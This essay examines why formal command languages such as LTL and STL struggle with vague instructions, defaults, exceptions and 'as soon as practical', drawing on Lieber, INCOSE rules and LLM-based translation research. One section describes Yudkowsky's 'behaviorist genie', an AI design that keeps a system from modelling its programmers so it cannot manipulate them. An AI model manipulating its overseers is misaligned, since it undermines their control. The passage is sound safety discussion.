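# What formal command languages cannot express: vagueness, defaults, exceptions and reasonableness standards

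## Ordinary instructions and the formal languages meant to carry them

A formal command language has a fixed grammar and an exact meaning, and a person can use it to tell a machine what to do. Engineers use such languages because a computer can check a robot's plan against a formula and, in favourable cases, construct a controller that provably satisfies it. Most people give instructions in ordinary language, though, which is full of phrases that have no ready counterpart in these languages, such as "don't make a mess", "as soon as practical" and "unless something more important comes up". To handle such phrases, logicians and engineers have built extensions that use degrees of truth, rules that hold by default, rankings of duties, and requirements that a machine may break at a penalty. Each extension needs information that the instruction does not contain. The main dispute is whether anyone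 can supply it without going back to the commander's intent, which is what the person giving the instruction wants achieved or avoided beyond its wording.

A commander here is anyone who gives an instruction. Suppose one asks a helper to paint a kitchen shelf and adds all three phrases. The helper spreads newspaper on the floor, ignores the drips that land on it, and wipes up the one that lands on the tiles. She does not rinse the brush in the fish tank, although nobody told her not to. Under "as soon as practical", she may finish lunch first, or wait until morning if the paint shop has closed, but she may not wait until next week. She stops painting if a child falls on the stairs and carries on if the phone rings with a sales call. If a neighbour has locked himself out, she has to judge whether to stop.

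The jurist Francis Lieber analysed a case of this sort in *Legal and Political Hermeneutics*, a nineteenth-century treatise on interpretation. A housekeeper hands a servant some money and says "fetch some soupmeat". Lieber counted eight things that the servant understands without being told. He should go at once, or when his other work allows, or the next day if it is already evening. The money is for the meat, not a present. He should buy the cut the household normally uses for soup, the best he can get at a fair price, from the usual butcher or a convenient stall. He should bring back the change, add nothing unpleasant or harmful to the meat, and remember that the meat is for the family, not for him.

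Lieber also argued that the housekeeper could not have made the instruction complete by saying all eight things aloud, because each specification would have needed new ones. He compared the attempt to nursery tales about a pedant so anxious to speak clearly that he never manages to ask for food, and starves. A note by Lieber's editor gives a real example. After a boiler explosion on the Thames steamer *Victoria* in 1838, a coroner's jury described a fireman's death in great detail, including the half bushel of hot cinders. The court still found the description defective, partly because it gave no time for the death. The jury had written that he "instantly died", but the judges held that "instantly" could mean the next day.

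Lieber held that only mathematics has an "absolute language" that expresses exactly what the speaker means and nothing else. His editor doubted that mathematical terms stay exact outside mathematics, and cited a lease in which a court read "a thousand" rabbits as twelve hundred. Formal command languages are an attempt to bring the exactness of mathematics to commands, and the same doubt applies to them. Their symbols have fixed meanings, but somebody has to decide which things in the world they refer to.

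### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a logic for sequences of states. Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for verifying computer programs. Its smallest unit is the atomic proposition, a statement that is either true or false in a given state. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) explains the logic with a mobile robot in a small building. A labelling function assigns to each state of the robot the set of atomic propositions that are true there, so a journey through the building produces a sequence of sets. One journey begins {lab, charger, wifi}, {lab, wifi}, {kitchen, wifi}, {room, wifi}, {lab, wifi}. The robot leaves its charger in the lab, visits the kitchen and then the meeting room, and returns to the lab, staying within wifi range throughout.

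The truth conditions determine whether a formula is true at a given step i of such a sequence. Here φ and ψ stand for arbitrary formulas.

- An atomic proposition p is true at step i if p belongs to the set at step i.
- ¬φ ("not φ") is true if φ is false, and φ ∧ ψ ("φ and ψ") is true if both parts are. "Or" (∨) and "if ... then" (→) are combinations of these.
- X φ ("next φ") is true at step i if φ is true at step i + 1.
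- φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") is true at step i if ψ is true at some step j, where j is i or later, and φ is true at every step from i up to but not including j.
- F φ ("eventually φ") is short for *true* U φ. It requires φ at some step from i onwards.
- G φ ("always φ") is short for ¬F¬φ. It requires φ at every step from i onwards.

Counting the robot's first state as step 0, F kitchen is true at the start because the kitchen appears at step 2. So is lab U kitchen, since the robot is in the lab at steps 0 and 1. X kitchen is false at step 0 and true at step 1. Combining the operators gives more useful requirements. G F kitchen requires the robot to keep returning to the kitchen forever, and G(kitchen → X room) sends it to the meeting room directly after every kitchen visit. The pattern G(request → F response) covers many orders of the form "whenever this happens, do that". The order of the symbols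 matters, since G ¬epoxy requires the robot to stay off the epoxy floor at all times, while ¬G epoxy only requires it to be off that floor at least once.

LTL does not measure time. Tumova and colleagues start a new step whenever an atomic proposition changes its truth value, so a step can last a second or several hours, and a response that comes a year after the request still satisfies F response. An engineer can instead sample the robot's state at regular intervals and count steps, but the formulas then need long chains of X operators.

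### Signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic (STL) uses explicit time intervals and numerical thresholds to describe signals, which are quantities that vary continuously, such as speed or distance. In place of atomic propositions, it has comparisons of the form μ(x) ≥ 0, where μ is a function of the signals x. Its temporal operators carry an interval. F[a,b] φ is true at time t if φ is true at some moment between t + a and t + b, and G[a,b] φ is true at t if φ is true at every moment in that interval. φ U[a,b] ψ is true at t if ψ is true at some moment in the interval and φ is true from t until then. An operator without an interval covers all future time.

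"Whenever the alarm sounds, go to the door within 30 seconds" goes into STL with little loss:

G( sound ≥ 80 → F[0,30] (distance ≤ 0.5) )

Here sound is the level at a microphone in decibels, and distance is the robot's distance from the door in metres. The instruction can be written this way because the commander stated the deadline and sensors can measure the rest. But the translator has added two numbers, 80 and 0.5, and chosen one reading of the instruction. The formula applies at every moment while the alarm is sounding, so if it rings for ten minutes, the robot has to be at the door at least once in every half-minute. If the commander meant one trip, within 30 seconds of the first ring, the translator needs a different formula, and a third if the commander wanted the robot to stay at the door.

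Small slips of this kind occur in textbook examples too. *ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates STL with a requirement on a car's automatic transmission. During the next 12 seconds, whenever the speed is above 45 metres per second, the engine speed should "remain below 2700 rpm within four seconds". The paper's formula is G[0,12](speed > 45 → F[1,4](rpm < 2700)). This requires the engine speed to be below 2,700 rpm only at a single moment, not to remain there, and the interval begins after one second, which is not in the English sentence.

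STL also has a numerical semantics, called robustness, which measures by how much a signal satisfies or violates a formula. For a comparison μ(x) ≥ 0, the robustness is μ(x). Negation reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, G takes the minimum over its interval, and F takes the maximum. In the alarm example, a robot whose closest approach to the door within the 30 seconds is 0.3 metres scores 0.2 on the part of the formula after the arrow, and one that gets stuck two metres away scores −1.5. These scores are margins around a threshold that someone has already chosen, so they can't be used to choose the threshold.

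### Controlled English and robot controllers

Few people who want a robot to do something can write such formulas. Controlled English is a subset of English in which each sentence has exactly one formal translation, so a program can translate what a person writes into logic. One such program is part of LTLMoP (Linear Temporal Logic MissiOn Planning), a toolkit for programming robots. *SUBTLE* (Marcus, Kress-Gazit and colleagues, 2016), the final report of a project funded by the US Army, describes LTLMoP's grammar as covering conditionals, goals, safety sentences and a few prepositions of place such as "between" and "near".

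The toolkit then compiles the formulas into a controller. It divides the atomic propositions into those that the environment controls, such as whether an intruder is visible, and those that the robot controls, such as whether its camera is on. The complete specification is a conditional: if the environment behaves as assumed, the robot behaves as required. Each half consists of initial conditions, safety conditions that must hold at every step, and goals that the robot or the environment must reach again and again. An algorithm searches for a strategy that fulfils the robot's half under every behaviour of the environment that the assumptions allow. A controller built from such a strategy is correct by construction, and if no strategy exists, the user learns this before the robot moves.

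Marcus and colleagues found that users of structured English still had to understand many details of the logic, and they replaced structured English with a parser for free English. Their robot serves under a commander in a search-and-rescue team. In a sample exchange, the commander orders it to report any hostages, defuse all the bombs it sees, and search a library, a classroom and a lab. The system looks up each verb in VerbNet, a large database that groups verbs by meaning, so "carry", "lug" and "haul" lead to the same command. Each command has a template for producing LTL. Language models now do much of this kind of translation.

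The templates can turn a short order into several logical conditions. "Go to the hallway" introduces an extra proposition that records whether the robot has visited the hallway. This proposition starts false, becomes true when the robot enters the hallway and stays true afterwards. The robot's goal is to make it true. "Don't go to the hallway" becomes the single safety condition G ¬hallway, rather than the negation of all these conditions.

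On the same pattern, "don't make a mess" would become G ¬mess, once a programmer had added the command to the system's vocabulary and given the robot a way to detect a mess. Marcus and colleagues assume that somebody can specify in advance how words link to the robot's capabilities. "Go to all patient rooms" works in their hospital example because whoever set up the scenario tagged certain rooms "patient".

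### Three senses of "cannot express"

The claim that a formal language cannot express an instruction has at least three meanings, and the remedies have little in common.

Some limits on what formal languages can express have been proved. Wolper (1983), in *Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive*, proved that no formula of linear temporal logic (LTL) is true of exactly those sequences in which a proposition p holds at every even-numbered step and may or may not hold at the others. People can easily give an instruction of this form, such as "water the seedlings every second day, and on the days between if you like". A formula that makes watering and not watering alternate is too strict, because it rules out watering every day, which the instruction permits.

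The proof uses sequences in which p holds at every step except step i. Wolper works up from the smallest parts of a formula to the whole to show that a formula with n occurrences of X has the same truth value on all such sequences where i is greater than n. This is roughly because each X refers to the step exactly one ahead, while "always", "eventually" and "until" don't count steps. But the watering instruction is breached when i is even and followed when i is odd. Any LTL formula has the same truth value in both cases once i is greater than n, so no LTL formula has the meaning of the instruction.

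A stronger logic solves this problem. A regular expression, the notation programmers use for patterns in text, can express the condition in one line. A logic that can quantify over propositions can also express it, with a formula in which some marker q is true at step 0 and then alternates between true and false, and p holds wherever q does. *Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics* (2023) adopts a quantified logic because LTL cannot express that a proposition eventually holds at an odd position. Wolper preferred to add new operators defined by simple grammars. Quantification makes it far harder to decide whether a formula can be true at all, while his operators keep that problem in the same complexity class as for LTL. A logician can make either repair without asking the commander anything. None of the three phrases about the kitchen shelf runs into this kind of limit.

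"As soon as practical" raises a different problem. F painted is a valid LTL formula, but it is too weak because no delay violates it. In STL we can write F[0,T] painted, but this is a formula only after someone replaces T with a number. T is an open parameter, meaning a number, list, ranking or measure that the formalism needs and the instruction does not state. A single value of T would not suit the shelf-painter in all circumstances. Two hours is too short if the shop has closed, and two days lets her dawdle if it is open. The formula needs a rule that gives a value of T for each set of circumstances, which leaves much more to be specified than a single number.

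Fang and colleagues sort gaps into three types, according to which part of an STL formula is missing. Words like "soon", "later" and "in a moment" leave out the time interval. A requirement that a signal "will decrease" leaves out a numerical value. Other sentences leave the logical connection between a condition and its consequence unclear. Their system asks the user to fill the gap before it writes any formula. In their running example, it asks how much the signal should decrease, and the user answers 0.5.

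They call all these gaps vagueness and distinguish them from ambiguity. Philosophers often use "vague" more strictly, for words that have borderline cases, such as "soon". "Decrease" is hardly vague in that sense, since any fall is a decrease, but it can still leave a parameter open. An ambiguous expression has several separate readings, each of which may be exact. For example, "whenever the alarm sounds" can refer to the first ring or to every moment of ringing. A commander can usually say which reading he meant. But if he is asked how many minutes "soon" is, he may name a number that he did not have in mind until then, and the formula will treat an arrival one second past that limit as a failure, though he would not.

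The remaining sense of "cannot express" is the easiest to overlook, because the formula looks complete. G ¬mess is short and grammatical, and a synthesis program will accept it, but all the difficulty of the instruction is in defining the atom "mess". LTL uses only the truth value of an atomic proposition, so *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), which uses LTL for robots, allows a state predicate or an event as an atom only "provided its meaning is specified". Tumova and colleagues give both "There is a cup on the table" and "The robot is at a safe distance from a human" as examples of atomic propositions. A camera can more or less settle the first, but someone has to decide what "safe" means before the second can be checked.

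An undefined atom also weakens the guarantee that makes formal methods attractive. A proof that a controller satisfies G ¬mess shows only that the robot never enters a state which the labelling function marks as a mess. If the function marks only liquid on the floor, the robot will provably never leave liquid there but may still stack the dirty pans on the bed. The temporal part of the formula is also open to argument, since neither G ¬mess nor F G ¬mess matches the shelf-painter's conduct. G ¬mess forbids even a momentary mess, which rules out most cooking, while F G ¬mess requires only that the place eventually becomes and stays clean, with no deadline.

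A translator can often choose whether to spell out a vague condition or name it with a single atom. "Keep painting unless something more important comes up" could become painting U (finished ∨ fire ∨ injury), with a list of events that somebody has to complete. It could also become painting U (finished ∨ more_important), which has nothing left to fill in but leaves the whole ranking of human concerns to one atom. A robot can't act on the second formula until someone writes the list, a ranking, or a program that computes one.

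### What an extension has to be given

The extensions logicians have proposed mostly deal with open parameters and undefined atoms. The notation is seldom the obstacle, so a fair test of an extension starts with the information it requires, such as a curve giving the degree to which ten minutes is "soon", a list of exceptions, or a penalty for breaking a vase.

It then matters whether the commander provides this or an engineer who has never met the commander does, as when a programmer tags the patient rooms. Tumova and colleagues describe two ways to produce a specification. In one, a person enters the formula, either directly or through a more convenient medium such as structured English. In the other, a program learns the formula or its thresholds from examples of good and sometimes bad behaviour. In that case, the people who performed the examples have supplied the numbers, perhaps without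 thinking of them as numbers.

A commander's intent can be written into the specification before the task begins, or the machine can consult it while acting, by estimating what the commander wants or by asking. Lieber's servant does both. He knows beforehand which cut the house uses for soup, and if the butcher has sold out, he can guess what the housekeeper would prefer or go back and ask her. The robot of Marcus and colleagues works almost entirely from intent specified in advance. The commander receives progress reports and can change the robot's orders during the mission, but he has to notice the need for a change himself, because the robot does not estimate what he would want in a situation its orders do not cover.

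Finally, rules sometimes have to be applied to cases that nobody foresaw. Lieber observed that laws written before railways existed referred to highways, and asked whether a railway is a highway. His editor reports that a North Carolina court said no in a case about a statute that punished robbery in or near a highway with death. Yet American courts almost universally treated railways as improved highways for the purpose of taking private land for public use. The answer depended on what the rule was for. A labelling function lacks this flexibility because it gives each state in the designer's model the label that the code assigns. A kind of state that the designer never considered is either missing from the model or gets its label by accident.

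### An AI that does not model minds

These questions bear directly on a proposal by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. He uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "genie" for an advanced AI that carries out a series of limited tasks from a user. *Behaviorist genie*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, defines a behaviorist genie as one whose designers have prevented it from modelling minds in more detail than some approved class of models allows. Such a genie could be extremely good with material objects and technology but know little about people.

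The restriction is meant to remove several dangers at once. An AI without a detailed model of its programmers is less able to manipulate them. It also does not simulate people in such detail that the simulations might themselves be persons it could harm, and it does not reason about distant superintelligences. The article still describes the restriction as very severe, because it blocks some obvious ways of working out what people value, even just to understand a command. A commenter below the article doubts that anyone would accept such a loss of usefulness for safety, and adds that an AI that becomes dangerous as soon as it thinks about people probably has something deeply wrong with it that will cause trouble in another way.

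When the butcher has sold out, Lieber's servant imagines what the housekeeper would say, a method that a behaviorist genie cannot use. If a formal language can express everything intended by "don't make a mess" in advance, the genie can accept the order as a formula about floors, pans and fish tanks, and needs no theory of the person who gave it. If some of the intent has to be supplied while the genie is acting, it must either stop and ask, which requires it to recognise when it should, or keep some model of the commander. Arbital allows for a little such modelling, suggesting that the programmers might be a special case, with some of their intentions modelled in more detail but still not well enough for the genie to manipulate them. Whether this limited model would be enough for ordinary instructions depends on how much of the instructions' content people can write down beforehand.

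## How translators into formal languages handle vague instructions

Companies that build aircraft, cars or medical devices write requirements, which are sentences stating what a product must do. The person who writes a requirement is a commander in the sense used above, although he may never meet the engineers who carry it out. Some engineers translate requirements into temporal logic so that a program can check a design against them. When a requirement contains a phrase like "as soon as possible", the translator can refuse to translate it, guess what the writer meant, ask him, or keep several formulas and try to satisfy them together. These choices differ in who supplies the missing information and when.

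### Banning vague words

The International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), a professional body, tries to keep vague phrases out of requirements. Of the 42 rules in its *Guide to Writing Requirements* (2023), rule 7 is to avoid vague terms, such as "several", "about", "adequate" and "reasonable", and rule 8 is to avoid escape clauses, such as "where possible", "if necessary" and "to the extent practical". All three phrases about the kitchen shelf would break the guide's rules. "As soon as practical" is an escape clause, "unless" is on rule 19's list of words to avoid, and "don't make a mess" goes against the advice in rule 16 to avoid "not".

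One reason for the ban is that nobody can test whether a product meets a requirement containing "usually" or "adequate". Another is that an escape clause gives the developer an excuse to leave something out, and a reader of the contract could treat the whole requirement as optional even though it contains "shall". This second reason assumes that the two sides have different interests. A supplier working for a fixed price may well be looking for something to leave out, unlike the helper in the kitchen, who isn't trying to get out of painting the shelf.

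INCOSE also objects to vague wording because it lets the developer make decisions that belong to the customer. In one of its examples, a flight information system has to display tracking information for "relevant aircraft", which leaves the developer to decide which aircraft are relevant. The improved version covers each aircraft within 20 kilometres of the airfield while the system is in operation. The figure of 20 is an open parameter that the customer has to supply. Once that figure is set, the system must display a light aircraft that is 19 kilometres away and leaving, but it does not have to display a fast jet heading for the runway from 21 kilometres away.

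An easier way to comply is to delete the vague words. INCOSE does this with a requirement that a navigation device display the user's location "where there is sufficient space". The improved version drops the clause about space. An engineer can now test the requirement, but its meaning has changed. The original allowed the device to leave the location out on a crowded screen, while the new version requires the device to show it whatever it covers up. The same method turns the shelf instruction "paint it as soon as practical" into "paint it".

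INCOSE applies the ban on vague wording less strictly to needs, which express what people expect of a product, than to requirements, which the finished product has to meet. A company may state that its aircraft should offer "class-leading comfort", and its developers then turn this into seat dimensions and leg room. Rule 20 also moves any statement of purpose out of the requirement and into a separate rationale field, which a program checking the requirement does not use.

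In one of INCOSE's examples, the need is for "allowable" levels of arsenic in drinking water. The requirement sets a limit of less than 10 parts per billion, and the rationale records that this is the US Environmental Protection Agency's limit. If the agency lowered its limit, the requirement would be wrong even though it was still clear, and someone who had read the rationale could notice the error.

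INCOSE tells authors to replace "eventually", "until" and "before" with specific timing constraints (rule 35) and warns against "always" and "never" (rule 26). But "always", "eventually" and "until" are the main operators of the temporal logic LTL, so a requirement that follows these rules is likely to need STL or another logic with explicit times.

### Guessing what the author meant

Authors still write vague requirements, and researchers have built programs that translate them as they stand. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one called REQ2LTL. A language model first breaks a sentence into a tree. The outer layers record when the requirement applies, the inner layers hold the logical and temporal relations, and the leaves are atomic propositions. An ordinary program then checks the tree and converts it into a linear temporal logic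 (LTL) formula by fixed rules. If the sentence doesn't indicate when the requirement applies, REQ2LTL treats it as always applying and puts G, the LTL operator for "always", in front of the formula.

Ma and colleagues tested the program on 112 requirements from two spacecraft systems, one that turns the craft or its solar panels towards the Sun and one that manages the thrusters. To produce a reference formula for each requirement, two members of a team of two aerospace engineers and three formal verification researchers translated it independently. The experts settled differences by discussion, and a senior engineer reviewed the results. A program's formula counted as correct if two experts agreed that it was equivalent to the reference formula.

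The language model GPT-4o reached 43.8% when the researchers simply asked it for a translation, and 88.4% as part of REQ2LTL. It had already found 98.5% of the atomic propositions without help, so most of its errors came from combining them. REQ2LTL also produced a grammatical formula every time, though a grammatical formula can still have the wrong meaning. The method in *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (English, Simon and colleagues, 2025) guarantees grammatical formulas another way, by letting the model choose only symbols that the grammar allows at each point.

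According to Ma and colleagues, the errors that REQ2LTL still makes come from unclear or incomplete wording. In their example, a control system receives a verified command to fly to a new waypoint. It should "as soon as possible" start its heading adjustment function, and ultimately reduce the deviation to less than 2 degrees. With shortened names, the program's formula was

G( command → (F adjust ∧ F deviation < 2) )

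and the experts' formula was

G( command → (X adjust ∧ F deviation < 2) )

Suppose that the command arrives at step 100. The program's formula sets no deadline, so it accepts a system that starts adjusting at step 101, step 500 or step five million. The experts' formula requires the adjustment function to be running at step 101, whether or not that is possible. If the craft has to finish an emergency manoeuvre first and begins adjusting at step 104, the earliest it can, most people would agree that it started as soon as possible, but it has violated the experts' formula.

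LTL can express the idea that both formulas leave out. The formula ¬possible U (possible ∧ adjust) is true if the system starts adjusting at the first step where adjusting is possible. However, someone has to define "possible", which is a new atomic proposition. A later section describes logics that instead assign degrees to "soon".

Ma and colleagues say only that the model cannot settle the timing without "domain-specific understanding", which does not show that the experts were right to read "as soon as possible" as X, "at the next step". The experts may have had that understanding. Control software often repeats a fixed cycle, and if nothing can ever delay the heading adjustment, the next cycle is the earliest possible moment and X is right. But that depends on the particular system and does not follow from the English sentence, and Ma and colleagues do not report asking whoever wrote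 the requirement about it.

The same team read more loosely a requirement that in a certain mode an output "will be set" to one of four values. GPT-4o's plain translation required the output to have one of those values whenever the system was in that mode. The experts instead used F, which allows any finite delay, reasoning that the system may need time to work out the value. They allowed this delay although the sentence does not mention one, but they had allowed none beyond the next step for "as soon as possible", a phrase that seems to tolerate some. Both choices may suit the systems, but a translator who had only the sentences could hardly have predicted them.

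Experts can also add a condition by accident. Under one requirement, the navigation system must combine the angles from two modules, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, unless it switches to a single module or the GPS signal returns. The reference formula translates "unless" as U, the "until" operator, which requires one of the two events to happen eventually. A flight on which both modules keep working and the GPS signal never returns would violate the formula, although nothing in the requirement forbids it. A weaker "until", (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ, allows φ to hold forever. A program that used the weaker operator here would have translated the requirement more accurately but would not have matched the reference.

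Ma and colleagues left out requirements with explicit time limits, such as a response within five seconds, because LTL cannot express them. A requirement that followed INCOSE's advice and replaced "as soon as possible" with a number of seconds would therefore have been excluded from the test, while one that kept the vague phrase was included and had to be translated using X or F. The 88.4% figure measures how often the program chose the same option as the experts from the few that LTL offers.

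Engineers used a diagram of the tree to correct all 13 faulty formulas within ten minutes. For the heading adjustment, they replaced one F with an X. Correction is quick for someone who already knows the right answer, and here the experts provided that answer on the commander's behalf.

Newer models have not removed the difficulty. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) tested six models, including GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on 15 requirements from real software documents, with five attempts per model at each requirement. On the two requirements that the researchers had labelled ambiguous, 87% and 97% of attempts succeeded. However, the reviewers accepted any formula that fitted the sentence, so a sentence with several sensible readings had several correct translations. The scores are therefore good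 evidence that the models seldom choose an absurd reading, but weaker evidence that they choose the one the requirement's writer intended.

The models did worst on a requirement that looked simple. It allows a manual override of an automatic mode, except under two special conditions. Only 17% of the attempts succeeded. A typical formula was

G( (automatic ∧ ¬condition1 ∧ ¬condition2) → X override_permitted )

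This formula permits the override in ordinary cases but does not forbid it under the two conditions, because an "if ... then" formula is true whenever its "if" part is false. A system that always permits the override would satisfy it.

### Asking the author

A translator who can reach the author can ask questions instead of guessing. ClarifySTL, a system by Fang and colleagues, uses one language model to detect a gap in a requirement and name its type, and another to turn this into a question. The system adds the answer to the requirement and repeats the process until it detects no more gaps. A similar cycle then deals with ambiguity. Requirements took 3.7 rounds on average.

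The detector was correct about 89% to 92% of the time, depending on the test set. Three computer science students with some training in STL were correct 79% to 82% of the time, and the best general-purpose language model reached 73% at most. To train the detector, Fang and colleagues had GPT-4o make precise requirements vague. For example, it changed "speed exceeds 50" to "speed is high", and an interval of 0 to 10 time units to "within the next period of time".

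GPT-4o made each sentence vague by removing a number, so the correct answer is that number. But a real commander who says "soon" may never have had a number in mind.

The human evaluation has a similar weakness. Ten students and researchers, each with at least three years' experience of STL, answered the system's questions about requirements from two synthetic collections. In one of them, DeepSTL, a program sampled formulas at random and turned them into English with templates, so the participants were answering questions about behaviour that nobody had ever wanted. Three participants handled each faulty requirement, and 87.2% of the pairs of resulting formulas matched. Three people have little reason to choose the same number when a sentence lacks one, so agreement this high suggests that the participants could usually work out the expected answer from the sentence or from their instructions.

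The questions improved the formulas. On DeepSTL, the system's accuracy was 67%, compared with 53% for the best earlier system. Accuracy here is the share of symbols that match the reference formula, position by position, so a formula with one badly wrong number can still score close to 100%. Fang and colleagues also generated sample signals and checked whether each one satisfied both the system's formula and the reference formula, or neither. The two formulas agreed on 83% of the signals for DeepSTL and 85% for the other collection.

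Even a complete set of answers does not guarantee a faithful formula, as the paper's own running example shows. The user begins with a requirement that, between 10 and 150 seconds, if signal x₁ exceeds 0.2, then signal x₂ will decrease for the next 30 seconds. After two questions, the requirement is that x₂ will decrease 0.5 for the next 30 seconds, starting from the first time x₁ exceeds 0.2. The system then produces

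F[10,150](x₁ > 0.2) → G[0,30](x₂ < 0.5)

Suppose that x₁ first exceeds 0.2 at 100 seconds. According to the sentence, x₂ should decrease between 100 and 130 seconds. The formula instead restricts x₂ from 0 to 30 seconds and has no effect on it afterwards, because G[0,30] is outside the operator that detects the crossing and so counts from time zero. The user had answered a question about this point, but the formula does not reflect the answer.

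The formula also requires x₂ to be below 0.5 rather than to decrease by 0.5. A fall from 3 to 2.5 therefore violates it, while a constant value of 0.4 satisfies it. A faithful version would compare x₂ with its value at the crossing. STL comparisons use only the current values of signals, so an engineer would first have to add a signal that records the difference. The questions also did not establish whether x₂ should fall by 0.5 at once and stay there or fall by that amount gradually over the 30 seconds.

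The system relies on the user to notice that something is missing. If the user replies that the sentence is not vague, the system passes it on unchanged, and a language model writes a formula anyway. The system also asks all its questions before the task begins, so an answer of "by tomorrow evening" for the shelf would stand even if the paint shop was closed until Monday.

### Keeping several formulas

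A translator who can't decide between formulas may be able to keep several. *Planning with Uncertain Specifications* (2020), by the roboticists Ankit Shah, Shen Li and Julie Shah, describes a robot that plans with a set of LTL formulas, each with a probability. In the paper's example, people demonstrated how to set a dinner table, and a program inferred from the demonstrations how probable each formula was.

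When the robot has several candidate formulas, it needs a rule for judging how well its behavior satisfies them. Shah, Li and Shah set out four such rules. Under one, the robot uses only the most probable formula. Under another, it weights each formula by its probability and satisfies as much of the total weight as it can.

The difference shows up in the painting of the shelf. Suppose that a program has watched the commander do small jobs around the house and has arrived at three readings of "as soon as practical", with time in hours:

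- F[0,2] painted, with probability 0.5
- F[0,24] painted, with probability 0.3
- F[0,72] painted, with probability 0.2

If the robot has paint, it can finish within two hours and satisfy all three formulas. If the shop is closed until morning, the earliest it can finish is, say, 15 hours from now. A robot that considers only the most probable formula can no longer satisfy it, so it has no reason to prefer finishing tomorrow to finishing next month. A robot that weighs all three formulas scores 0.5 for finishing within a day and 0.2 for finishing on the third day, so it buys the paint in the morning, as the helper would, without needing a rule about closed shops.

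The method still fails in cases that the three formulas do not cover. If a burst pipe makes the kitchen unusable for four days, the robot can no longer satisfy any of the formulas, and nothing in them makes it paint the shelf at all. And because the formulas concern only time and leave out the other considerations that "practical" includes, the robot would let lunch burn on the stove if that were the only way to finish within two hours.

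The commander still supplies the missing information, but he does so by demonstration, so he does not have to invent a number for "soon". His demonstrations are evidence only about the circumstances in which he gave them, and the program can assign probabilities only to the kinds of formulas its designers included. If the commander never ran out of paint during the demonstrations, the probabilities for formulas with longer delays depend on what the designers assumed at the start.

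It would take less effort to ask a language model for the same translation many times and count the results. Fang and colleagues do something close to this to find ambiguity. Their system samples several formulas for one sentence, translates them back into English and looks for differences. It uses the differences only to choose a question to ask the user, and it ends with a single formula. Sampling more than about three formulas brought little further benefit.

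Treating such counts as probabilities would be riskier. Newcomb and Ochoa measured how often two attempts by the same model produced formulas with the same structure. GPT 5.2 had the highest success rate on single attempts, at 83%, but its formulas matched in only 37% of the pairs. In several cases the formulas looked different but meant the same thing, so a simple count would have overstated the model's uncertainty. Grouping equivalent formulas would give a better count, but even that would at best reflect how people in general use a phrase like "as soon as practical". A commander with guests arriving at six may want something else.

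## "As soon as practical": logics with degrees of promptness

Neither of the two ordinary ways of writing "paint the shelf as soon as practical" captures its meaning. F painted sets no deadline, like REQ2LTL's formula for the spacecraft's heading adjustment. F[0,24] painted sets a 24-hour deadline but counts a slightly late finish as total failure. Some logics keep a deadline but leave its length open. Others give each delay a score, so that a slightly late result is only slightly worse.

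### Deadlines without a number

Engineers who write F rarely mean that any delay will do. *From liveness to promptness* (Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi, 2007) observes that designers tend to read it as "within k steps" for some k that they do not know. They often cannot write k into the formula, because it may depend on a system that nobody has built yet. The paper therefore adds an operator to LTL, F_p or "prompt eventually", that does not specify k. A system satisfies F_p painted if there is some k such that every run of the system reaches a painted shelf within k steps.

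The operator F_p is stricter than F. Suppose the kitchen is tidy today, and the helper may paint on any one day or not at all. Painting makes the kitchen untidy for that day, and afterwards it stays tidy forever. Every run satisfies F G tidy, "eventually always tidy". But F_p G tidy is false because no single bound k works for every run, since the helper can always paint on day k + 1.

To check such formulas without searching for k, Kupferman and colleagues add a proposition that colours the steps of a run in alternating green and red blocks, and require the run to reach each prompt goal within about two blocks. They require only that the blocks be finite, but in a controller with n states this also bounds their length. A controller that stayed in one colour for much more than n steps would repeat a state and could then loop forever without changing colour. A controller built this way therefore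 reaches its prompt goals within 2n + 2 steps. Checking a system against a formula with F_p is no harder, in terms of complexity class, than checking it against ordinary LTL.

The commander does not have to supply a number, but the guarantee is weak. A system in which the shelf can go unpainted for up to a thousand days satisfies F_p painted with k = 1,000. For a single run, F_p adds nothing to F, because any shelf that is eventually painted is painted after some definite time. An engineer can use F_p to reject designs that put no limit on the wait, but a helper cannot use it to decide whether to finish lunch before painting the shelf on a particular afternoon.

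*Robust Linear Temporal Logic* (Tabuada and Neider, 2015) presents a logic that grades how well a specification is met without requiring users to supply numbers. It has five truth values. For G p ("always p"), these correspond, from best to worst, to the following cases: p always holds, p fails only finitely often, p both holds and fails infinitely often, p holds only finitely often, and p never holds. G painted gets the same value for a shelf that becomes painted after an hour and one that becomes painted after a year, provided both stay painted. Each was unpainted for only a finite time, and a logic would need a measure of delay to distinguish them.

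### Measuring lateness from a deadline

STL's robustness scores are numerical, but the kind described earlier can be a very poor measure of lateness. In the alarm example, the robot stuck two metres from the door scored −1.5. Another robot, approaching at two metres per second, is still 2.5 metres away when its 30 seconds run out. It scores lower, at −2, although it comes within the required half-metre one second later and the first robot never does.

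*Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the general reason, that robustness in space does not reflect shifts in time. Engineers can instead use time robustness, which *Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications* (2021) describes as a second numerical measure for the same formulas. It is the largest shift, earlier or later, that leaves the formula's truth value unchanged, with a minus sign if the formula is false. The robot that is one second late now scores about −1, while no shift would make the formula true for the stuck one. A robot that reaches the door after 21 seconds and stays there scores 9, because it could have arrived nine seconds later and the formula would still be true.

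Time robustness still gives "and" the smaller of two scores. *Temporal Relaxation of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications for Resilient Control Synthesis* (2022) gives an example in which a robot completes one subtask but violates the other, and the violation determines the score. More importantly for "as soon as practical", the scores are measured from a deadline. If a commander says "by six", time robustness can measure how badly the helper missed the deadline, but "as soon as practical" gives no deadline to measure from.

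### Discounting delay

Almagor, Boker and Kupferman (2016), in *Formally Reasoning About Quality*, measure delay from the instruction itself. They argue that a logic with only two truth values cannot capture the difference between near and far, because that difference is a matter of degree. Nesting X ("next") operators only divides the future into a limited number of near zones and one endless far zone.

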